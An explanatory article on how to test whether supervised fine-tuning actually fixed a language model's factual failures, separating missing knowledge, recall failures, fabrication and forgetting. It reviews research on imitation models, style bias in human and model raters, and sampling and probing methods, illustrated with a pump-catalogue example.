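# Testing whether fine-tuning fixed a specific failure: missing knowledge and fabricated facts in language models

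## What does it mean to test a fine-tuned model against a specific failure?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on example prompts and answers so that it imitates those answers. Companies and researchers use it to change how a model behaves on a task, often to fix a particular fault, such as getting certain facts wrong or making them up. Testing the tuned model against that fault means asking the model the same questions before and after tuning and counting how often the fault occurs each time. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the fault, because several quite different faults can produce the same wrong answer.

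### What fine-tuning trains

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first create a base model by training it on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually follows a higher probability.

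The model stores facts in its parameters along the way, but unevenly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on a base model's errors for facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, continues with George W. Bush's name and then drifts into scraps of internet text about governors, gambling law and plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which its developers made from that base model by SFT and further stages, gives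 the name, adds Bush's dates in office and stops. Both models produced the fact, and the later training changed the form of the reply.

SFT keeps the objective of the first stage and changes the text. Each example consists of a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, and each term contains the probability the model gives to one token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The formula follows Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a common fine-tuning tool. When the data come as prompts and answers, the tool by default leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained only to write answers.

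The loss falls whenever the example answer becomes more probable, whether or not that answer is true. If an example contains a wrong date, training raises the probability of that date just as it would for the correct one.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that SFT also shapes when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it presents a claim. OpenAI, which is now winding down its fine-tuning service, recommends SFT in its guide *Model optimization* for classification, nuanced translation, producing output in a fixed format and correcting failures to follow instructions. If a model needs information from outside its training data, the guide recommends putting that information in the prompt.

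### One wrong figure, five errors

For example, a company might sell 400 kinds of pump and use an instruction-following language model to answer customers' questions about them. The model has learned some of the catalogue from public web text, but it lacks facts about many other pumps and invents specifications for those. The company plans to fine-tune it on questions and answers that staff write from the data sheets. A customer asks for one pump's maximum operating pressure, and the model answers 16 bar, but the data sheet lists 10 bar. Any of five errors could have caused this wrong answer.

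The model may have missing knowledge, meaning that its parameters don't contain the figure, perhaps because the pump came out after the developers had collected their training text.

Alternatively, the parameters may hold the figure, but the model does not produce it when a customer asks in an ordinary way. This is a recall failure. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish recall failures from missing knowledge. They give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band, but fail to name the band when asked about the club. The assistant might likewise complete a paragraph from the old catalogue with "10 bar" and still answer 16 to the customer. An accuracy score treats the two errors alike, but their remedies differ. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models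 or broader training text for missing knowledge, and later training, such as SFT, for recall failures. Telling the two errors apart requires separate tests of what the model has stored.

An assistant that does not know a figure can avoid a wrong answer by saying so, which is a refusal. If it instead states a specific figure that is false or unsupported, it fabricates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Both terms often apply to the same reply, because "fabrication" describes what the model did and "missing knowledge" describes what it lacked. A company can fix either problem without fixing the other. For example, teaching an assistant to decline does not give it the missing facts.

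Tuning can also introduce errors. If the assistant correctly answered 10 bar before the company tuned it and answers 16 now, the error is factual forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for the damage that training on new facts does to a model's knowledge of old ones. Recognising this error requires a record of the model's answer before tuning.

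Finally, the company's software may have put the data sheet, which lists "10 bar", in the prompt. In that case, the assistant contradicted a supplied document when it answered 16.

The cure for each error looks different, and for each there is a change that an observer could take for a cure.

| Error | What a successful fix looks like | What one could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The right figure for pumps the model knew nothing about, however the customer phrases the question | The right figure only in reply to the wording used in training |
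| Recall failure | The right figure for pumps whose facts the model already held, including pumps absent from the tuning data | The right figure only where a training example supplied it |
| Fabrication | A refusal where the model lacks the figure, and answers as before where it has it | Refusals across the whole catalogue |
| Factual forgetting | Every figure that was right before tuning is still right | An unchanged total, with new successes hiding new errors |
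| Contradiction of a document | The figure on the sheet, even where the model's stored figure differs | A stored figure that happens to match the sheet |

Evaluators test for the last error differently, by supplying documents and varying their contents. A wrong answer in that kind of test reveals little about what the model's parameters hold, because the fact was in the prompt. From here on, the pump assistant answers questions without a data sheet.

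Many papers would call most of these errors "hallucinations", which obscures the differences between them. Papers also define the term differently. Becker and colleagues use it for generated claims that contradict real-world facts, while Kaplan and colleagues use it for incorrect answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Suppose the company asks for the pressure rating of each of its 400 pumps. Before tuning, the assistant gets 240 right and invents 160. After tuning, it declines to answer for 80 of those 160, still invents the other 80, and gives wrong figures for 20 pumps that it used to get right. Hallucinations have fallen from 160 to 100 by the first definition but risen from zero to 20 by the second, which always starts at zero because it counts only answers that were correct before tuning.

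Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, raise the same worry about claims that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Their example is a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count that as a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not. They propose that every evaluation state its reference for truth and which source prevails when two conflict. For the pumps, the company could name the current data sheet as the reference and let it override any older catalogue page.

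### The failure, the baseline and the held-out question

The target failure is the specific error that the tuning is meant to remove, described precisely enough for a grader to score each answer for it. A usable description would be "When a customer asks for the maximum operating pressure of a pump in the current catalogue, the assistant states a figure that differs from the data sheet." "The assistant makes things up about our pumps" is too vague.

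Even this needs rules for answers that are hard to grade. "145 psi" is 10 bar in another unit and should pass. "Somewhere between 5 and 20 bar" is true but not very useful. Calderon and colleagues use separate labels for answers that are correct at a different level of detail and for answers that a grader cannot score. "Probably 16 bar" is a weaker claim than "16 bar", and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as the same.

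Refusals also need their own label. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues observe that under this scheme a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so the scheme works against a company that wants fewer invented figures. Declining to answer about an unknown pump is a success if the target is fabrication, but still a failure if the target is missing knowledge, because the customer has no pressure rating.

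The baseline is the untuned model, meaning the model as it was just before the fine-tuning under test. In its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tells customers to set up evaluations before they invest in tuning, and to compare the tuned model with the one they started from. OpenAI calls the starting model the base model, but researchers mostly use that term for a model that has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The pump assistant was already past that stage when the company got it.

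The baseline test also needs a prompt that helps the untuned model answer in the expected format. A base model given only a question may ramble, and a grader would then mistake a formatting problem for missing knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, address this by placing four example questions with answers before each test question. The pump company should give the untuned assistant the best instructions it has. If it tunes the assistant and rewrites the instructions between tests, it cannot tell which change caused any improvement.

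A held-out question is a test question that was not in the tuning data. OpenAI recommends setting part of the dataset aside before training and using it for the comparison. This is sound advice for a format or a skill, because an assistant that correctly lays out its replies for pumps that were not in the training data has learned the layout. Isolated facts are different. The pressure rating of one pump implies little about the rating of another, so tuning on 300 pumps is unlikely to teach the model the ratings of the other 100.

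The right held-out data therefore depends on the target failure. To find out whether the assistant learned new figures, the company has to ask about pumps in the tuning data, using wordings the data didn't contain. It can test for other changes by asking about pumps it left out of the tuning data. If the untuned model gave a pump's figures correctly, these questions will show any forgetting. If it held the figures but failed to produce them, they will show whether recall has improved. If it lacked the figures, they will show whether the assistant now declines to answer or still invents them. Kaplan and colleagues divide their questions similarly. They train on some facts the model already gives reliably and some it never gives, and hold out other reliable ones. They use accuracy on these three groups to measure, respectively, how well the model learns the task, acquires new facts and keeps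 old ones.

### Why the usual signs of progress fall short

Developers watch the loss during training. It nearly always falls, and it can fall without the model learning the missing fact. Suppose an example answer has ten tokens, nine of wording and one that carries the pressure figure. At first the model gives each wording token a probability of 0.5 and the figure 0.02, for a total loss of about 10.2 (using natural logarithms). After some training, the wording tokens are at 0.95 and the figure is still at 0.02. The loss has dropped by more than half, to about 4.4. Token accuracy, which Hugging Face's tool also logs, is the share of positions where the model's most probable token matches the example, and it would be 90% here. Loss on held-out answers has the same problem, since most of their tokens are wording too.

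When the loss does reach the figures, the model may have memorised little beyond the training answers. OpenAI calls this overfitting and saves copies of the model from several points in training so customers can return to an earlier one.

A general benchmark average has the opposite problem of covering too much. Lambert describes teams that train several versions and pick the best on a held-out suite of evaluations. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for general use, but few such suites contain questions about one company's pumps. If someone added all 400 pressure questions to a suite of 10,000 others, correcting 80 answers would raise the average by less than one percentage point, and a small loss elsewhere would cancel the gain. The average might even fall when the tuning works, if the assistant has learned to decline when it lacks a fact and also does so on benchmarks that give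 no credit for declining.

That leaves reading a few answers, which most people do first. If the tuned assistant still invents the pressure for one pump in five, a manager who tries five pumps at random will see no error about a third of the time. The manager also has to check each figure against its data sheet, because a tuned assistant phrases invented and correct ratings the same way. This similarity misled human raters when researchers trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT.

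## How can a tuned model look better when its facts have not improved?

In 2023 many people in the technology industry believed that a small team could match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning an openly available model on ChatGPT's answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained a series of imitation models and found that human raters scored them well, even though the models did badly on questions with known answers.

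### The imitation experiment

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Meta's family of base models. They trained most of their models by broad imitation, using ChatGPT's answers to whatever users asked. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats, about 27,000 answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

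About 70 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared answers to 255 prompts that were not in the training data. For each prompt, workers saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so the imitators did not necessarily win most comparisons. If 40% of pairs had been ties and the rest had split evenly, the result would also have been 70%. Even so, it puts these small models roughly level with ChatGPT.

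To test facts, the researchers used Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. A reply scores only if it matches a reference answer exactly. These are the percentages that each model got right:

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted imitation | 22 | 27 |

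ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation lowered the 7B model's score by seven points and the 13B model's by five, which left the 13B model with fewer than half as many right answers as ChatGPT, the system it had seemed to match. As the researchers added more conversations, the workers' ratings levelled off early and accuracy on Natural Questions slipped. Starting from a larger base model raised both.

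Targeted imitation did better. When the researchers trained only on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy rose by five points for the 7B model and seven for the 13B.

Broad imitation had taught the models ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model tuned on 150 million tokens of imitation data. That is close to the ceiling, since ChatGPT itself gave a list again only 83% of the time on a second attempt. The researchers also had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, classify the tone of the answers. It labelled 57% of LLaMA's answers authoritative before tuning and 98% after. The first 20 million tokens of data were enough to produce that change.

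In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, then a numbered list of differences, then a summary. Gudibande and colleagues marked ChatGPT's answer as mostly correct and the imitation model's as completely inaccurate.

### Did the tuned models really know less?

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation models learn style but not content. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but a Natural Questions score depends on more than a model's factual knowledge.

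Under exact match, if the reference answer is "Frank Sinatra", a model gets the point for replying "Frank Sinatra" but not for "Frank Sinatra sang it in the film". Training on ChatGPT's conversations pushes a model towards full sentences, so some of the lost points may have been right answers in the wrong form. The prompt did discourage long replies. According to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), it included three questions with brief answers and asked for one or two words at most. (The caption of the results table instead calls the test zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no examples.) But a model just trained on 150 million tokens of chat may not always have followed that instruction. Neither version of the paper counts the replies that contained the right name anywhere, which would show how much of the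 drop came from format.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, avoids this problem. Gudibande and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters, so a model lost no points for wordy replies. Broad imitation did not improve MMLU scores either, so the lack of improvement looks solid. The size of the loss on Natural Questions is less certain, and it would be premature to call it forgetting without reading the replies.

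Answer format may also have raised the score for targeted imitation. ChatGPT wrote the 6,000 training answers under an instruction to use "just a few words", and exact match favors short answers. One could estimate this effect by giving untuned LLaMA more example questions in its prompt and measuring how much its score rises.

Overlap between the training data and the test could also raise the score. To produce the targeted data, the researchers took ten questions from the Natural Questions validation set and repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them, asking for more of the same kind. They removed duplicates among the new examples but do not report comparing those examples with the test questions. They did compare the 255 prompts for the crowd workers with the training data, and removed any that closely resembled a training example. The ten seed questions could hardly matter by themselves. But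 when asked for questions about things with Wikipedia articles, ChatGPT will tend to choose famous things, as do people who type questions into Google, so the two sets may share some answers. For overlap alone to explain the 13B model's gain, the training data would have to contain the answers to at least 7% of the test questions. That seems high for 6,000 examples, but only the comparison could rule it out.

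Even if format and overlap explain little of the gain, it does not follow that the model learned new facts. If the answers to the test questions were mostly absent from the 6,000 examples, the model must already have held them, and tuning must have fixed a failure to recall them. Gudibande and colleagues lean towards this view, describing fine-tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge. Their experiment cannot confirm it because they did not test which of the answers LLaMA held before tuning.

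### Why human raters miss wrong facts

The crowd ratings and Natural Questions also disagree because they used different prompts. In a sample of 50 user requests from ShareGPT, the researchers classed 31% as requests to write something and only 16% as general questions. If the 255 rating prompts had a similar mix, workers had few facts to check in many of the answers, and a well-organised answer may have deserved its rating.

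However, people do miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and a different group to mark the same answers for ten types of error. The answers came from four language models and from human-written references, and the tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

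An assistant may therefore get a lower overall rating when it declines to answer a question it used to answer with an invented figure. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" have the same flaw.

Hosking and colleagues suspected that the workers who looked for errors were also open to influence, this time by tone. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the answers for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The authors marked a subset themselves with more care. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of markers found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

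| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | The authors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. A developer who relied on the crowd workers to compare the cautious answers with the authoritative ones would report that factual errors had fallen by about 70%, when by the paper's own count they had nearly doubled.

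The authors labelled 300 answers for factual errors across five settings (two of which varied the complexity of the language), so each percentage in their column rests on about 60 answers, and the apparent doubling could be partly chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The tone in this experiment came from an instruction, but imitation tuning shifts a model's tone the same way, raising LLaMA's share of authoritative answers from 57% to 98%. A tuned model could therefore appear to make fewer factual errors than its untuned version simply because it sounds more confident.

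In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately put errors into answers, so they knew which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited them by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions. Some versions were correct, some contained minor factual errors such as made-up names and numbers, and some contained major ones. For example, one answer's advice for dealing with stress includes drinking ten cups of coffee a day. Other versions were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50.

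Judges compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If version A has a rating *d* points above version B, its expected score against B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 100 points gives 0.64. The crowd column below comes from 377 workers. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They judged a sample of 200 pairs. Claude-1 was an early model from Anthropic.

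| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowd workers barely distinguished minor errors from major ones. They also preferred a long answer with about three major errors to a short answer with none, by a gap of 55 points, which gives the long answer an expected score of 0.58. The experts preferred the short correct answer, with an expected score of 0.69 against the long answer with major errors. But even they rated the short correct answer about the same as a long answer with several minor errors, such as invented names and incorrect numbers. An invented pressure rating for a pump would also count as a minor error.

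Wu and Aji recommend asking raters about accuracy separately. When they did this, the experts and GPT-4 ranked the answers mostly by how wrong they were, but the crowd workers did not improve much. Among short answers, the crowd workers gave the correct version 963 points for accuracy and the version with several major errors 955. Raters who don't look anything up are still giving only their impression, even when the question is specifically about accuracy.

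### Whether model judges do better

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often ask another language model to compare answers. Gudibande and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and saw the same pattern as with the crowd workers, except that GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more strongly. GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models stayed roughly flat as imitation data increased, but rose with the size of the base model.

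In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 penalized major errors much more heavily than the crowd workers did. But it ranked long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, giving the long answers an expected score of 0.65. The researchers found cases in which GPT-4 preferred the longer answer even though its own explanation identified factual errors. So it sometimes gave too little weight to errors it had detected, which is easier to correct than failing to detect them. When the researchers asked it to judge accuracy alone, the order reversed, and the short correct answers led by 1158 points to 993.

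*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined more directly how judge models weigh style and correctness. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters had ranked above GPT-4 on this benchmark. The researchers asked the judge to score style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall quality. Averaged over four judge models, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness.

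Those correlations do not prove that style drives the overall score, since a judge that favors an answer overall may score it higher on every criterion. An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. The researchers changed one important fact in each of the top-scoring model's answers, for instance by turning a claim that something always holds into a claim that it never does, and the model's benchmark score fell by 13%. When a language model rewrote the original answers in a sarcastic tone without changing their factual claims, the score fell by 96%. Shortening the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence and a planted error affects only one. But a single error can matter in practice, as when an otherwise excellent answer gives a customer the wrong pressure limit.

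Today's models have much broader knowledge than the GPT-4 of 2023, and as judges they may well catch more mistakes about general knowledge, but that would not help much with a private catalogue. However capable a judge is, it cannot tell that 16 bar should be 10 if it was never given the data sheet, and can only go by how plausible the answer looks. Its prompt needs to include the correct figure and an instruction to score the figure and ignore the prose.

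### Distilled models since 2023

LLaMA and the ChatGPT of early 2023 are several generations old, and their scores do not predict how a current model would respond to the same training. But the finding held up in the next generation. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) also conclude that this kind of training does not add knowledge. They tuned base models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama 2 family, on up to 326,000 examples. Some of the datasets consisted of answers written by ChatGPT, and others of answers written by people.

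Their experiments also suggest why. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains far fewer. For every token in a tuned model's answer, they checked how highly the untuned model would have ranked that token after the same preceding text. After LoRA tuning, the model mostly wrote what the untuned model would have written. The differences were largely in the first few words of each sentence, so the tuning had changed how the model began a statement but left most of its content alone. Full fine-tuning changed the wording throughout, and the answers became less factual. LoRA tuning on only 1,000 examples gave better answers than full fine-tuning on the largest dataset.

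Some of those quality scores came from GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of judge that Feuer and colleagues found lenient on facts, although Ghosh and colleagues also used human experts. They limit their claim to general instruction data and say that tuning for knowledge may need different datasets. The pump company's questions and answers, written from data sheets to teach particular figures, would be one example. Researchers are still concerned about damage to existing facts, as Kaplan and colleagues' 2026 work on factual forgetting shows.

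Developers now often train a small model on the written-out reasoning of a stronger one, a practice usually called distillation. They have good reason to expect more from this than from imitating chat, because a method of reasoning carries over to new problems in a way that an isolated fact does not. If the pump assistant learns from worked examples to convert bar into pounds per square inch, it can do the conversion for every pump whose rating it has learned. But the examples don't supply the ratings it was missing, and it will correctly convert an invented rating of 16 bar into 232 psi.

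Gudibande and colleagues saw a similar contrast in 2023 between a skill and a body of facts. In addition to Natural Questions, they tested summaries of CNN news articles, scoring them by how many words they shared with reference summaries. Broad imitation, which had lowered the 13B model's accuracy on facts, raised its summary score from 27 to 31. Training on ChatGPT's summaries of text from a different dataset, tl;dr, raised it to 34, so what the model learned from one kind of text helped it with another. Shared words are a crude measure, and part of that gain may again be style. A model also can't pick up a skill that its training data lacks. For example, broad imitation did not improve scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

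An average over several benchmarks can rise even when factual accuracy falls. Suppose a test suite is half mathematics and half factual questions, and a distilled model improves from 40% to 60% on the mathematics but drops from 20% to 15% on the facts. Its average rises from 30% to 37.5%. The developer could truthfully announce a large improvement, even though the model has become worse for a customer who wanted better facts.

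Comparing a distilled model with its teacher, or with a rival's model of the same size, does little to show whether distillation improved its facts, although release announcements often make these comparisons. The 13B model with targeted imitation scored 27, close to ChatGPT's 31, but it started at 20, so the tuning added 7 points. The baseline for distillation, as for any other tuning, is the model's own untuned version, and the questions should be purely factual, with no documents or search tools to supply the answers.

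## How can one tell before tuning whether a fact is missing or only hard to recall?

To tell missing knowledge from a recall failure, one has to test the model before tuning, which Gudibande and colleagues did not do with LLaMA. The test needs more than one question per fact. It also has to rule out a simpler explanation for a wrong answer, that the prompt did not make clear what kind of answer to give.

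### Getting a fair answer from the untuned model

Gekhman and colleagues put four solved examples of the same type of question in each prompt. For "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" (he was a geneticist), the examples ask the same about Nicolas Roeg, Crystal Geoffré, Maurice Blondel and Javier de Burgos, with the answers "film director", "actor", "philosopher" and "politician". These examples show that the answer should be a job title but give no information about Konopka. Four examples were enough to get answers in the right format from PaLM 2-S, the Google base model in their study. But a different four, also about occupations, could change the model's answer, so one prompt is not enough to determine which facts the model has learned.

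Exact-match grading can also understate what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that it had marked wrong. Ninety were in fact wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but more or less specific than the reference.

Some researchers have not even checked whether the model was wrong to begin with. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined research on knowledge editing, a group of methods for changing individual facts in a trained model. The field's usual datasets test whether the edited model gives the corrected fact, but their creators had not verified that the unedited model would get it wrong. Huang and colleagues put the questions from three of these datasets to Llama2-7B before any editing. It answered 47.40% correctly on WikiData-recent, 37.49% on ZsRE and 61.35% on WikiBio. A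 method that scores 100% on WikiBio has therefore corrected no more than 39% of the answers. One fine-tuning method scored 66.70% on WikiBio, only about five points above the unedited model.

HalluEditBench tests three models on questions written from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, the benchmark uses a sample of about 2,000 questions from the more than 12,000 that the model answered wrongly. Every model therefore scores 0% before editing, but a model that fails a question once may answer it correctly on a second try, which complicates any later comparison.

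Even these verified errors did not show that the models lacked the facts. The unedited models answered some questions correctly when the researchers asked about the same facts in other ways, such as rephrasing the question, reversing it or offering several choices. Luck could explain a right answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is less likely to explain a right answer to a rephrased open question.

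### Asking the same question 170 times

Gekhman and colleagues handle this variation by asking each question many times. In their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), each question appears in ten prompts, each with its own random set of four examples. The model answers each prompt once at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token, to give a "greedy" answer. It also answers each prompt 16 times at temperature 0.5, where it picks tokens partly at random. This produces 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones per question.

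The method estimates a quantity called P_Correct, the probability that model *M* gives the correct answer *a* to question *q* at temperature *T*. The estimates are simply the shares of correct answers:

$$\hat P_{\text{Correct}}(q,a;M,T=0)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}[g_i=a]$$

$$\hat P_{\text{Correct}}(q,a;M,T>0)=\frac{1}{160}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\mathbb{1}[s_{ij}=a]$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the greedy answer to prompt *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th sampled answer to it, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each question falls into one of four categories depending on the two shares. The last column gives the size of each category in EntityQuestions, the dataset of Wikidata facts that the researchers used.

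| Category | Greedy share | Sampled share | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? Always "Ernest Holmes", which is right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Between 0 and 1 | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? "Belmopan" with some prompts, the correct "Punta Gorda" with others | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | Above 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Greedy answers include "film director" and "actor"; the correct "journalist" turns up only in samples | 17% |
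| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? "Louisiana", "Texas" and others, never the correct "Hubbard County" | 36% |

The pump company could classify its own questions this way. Suppose that, for the pump whose data sheet lists 10 bar, it writes ten prompts, each with the ratings of four other pumps as examples. The greedy answer is 16 bar with eight of the prompts and 6 bar with the other two, so the greedy share is 0. Of the 160 sampled answers, 12 are 10 bar, a share of 0.075, so the fact is WeaklyKnown. It would be MaybeKnown if one greedy answer had been 10 bar, and Unknown if none of the greedy or sampled answers had been. Classifying the whole catalogue would take 68,000 short answers, which is feasible. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million for their dataset.

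WeaklyKnown is the least reliable category, because a single lucky sample can put a fact in it. A model that knows nothing about Scott McGrew might still answer "journalist" 2% of the time when asked the job of a person it doesn't know. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one "journalist" in 160 is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 96%. Pressure ratings are also easy to guess, since manufacturers favor a few round figures. The company can check for guessing by counting how often the assistant says "10 bar" about pumps with other ratings. If it does so in 7% of samples, 12 correct answers out of 160 is about what guessing would produce.

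The Unknown label proved reliable when Gekhman and colleagues tested it. They fine-tuned the model on various sets of other facts and then asked it the test questions again. No tuned version answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly, compared with up to 17.2% of the WeaklyKnown ones and 69.9% of the MaybeKnown ones. When the researchers used fewer than ten prompts to assign the label, tuned models answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly, so the extra prompts were worth using.

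The Unknown label therefore predicts well which questions a model will still fail after tuning on other facts. But both the label and the check on it depend on the model answering a short question. A fact that the model holds but cannot produce that way would be labeled Unknown and would also fail the check.

### Facts that a model holds but never states

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts of this kind. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. To limit lucky guesses, they asked only about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

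The researchers then added the correct answer to each list of candidates and scored every candidate with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question and an answer) to predict whether the answer is correct. They trained the probe on separate questions. For 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the models never got right, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. SliCK draws far fewer samples, and at a lower temperature, so it would label nearly all of these facts Unknown.

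One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and the reference answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

Some of the 9% could be luck. A probe that ranked answers at random would have a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of putting the correct one above *n* wrong ones. That chance is small with a hundred wrong answers, but the Volvo question had only four. Luck would not explain why the probe ranked answers more accurately than any score based on the model's output probabilities in all twelve combinations of model and question type. Its advantage varied a lot, averaging 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge in one model is a poor guide to the amount in another.

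In the same experiment, at least one of the 1,000 answers was right for 44% of the questions, but the probe picked a right one from those answers for only 24%. The researchers suggest that in many of the cases where the probe missed a right answer, the model had only guessed it. Sampling can therefore miss facts that the model holds, and it can also make the model seem to know facts that it doesn't.

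A probe needs access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a method that requires control only over how the reply begins. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model write the rest. They tested 16 open models on three sets of English questions, leaving out answers that were only one token long. Depending on the model, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token made accuracy worse, so the improvement depended on supplying the correct token.

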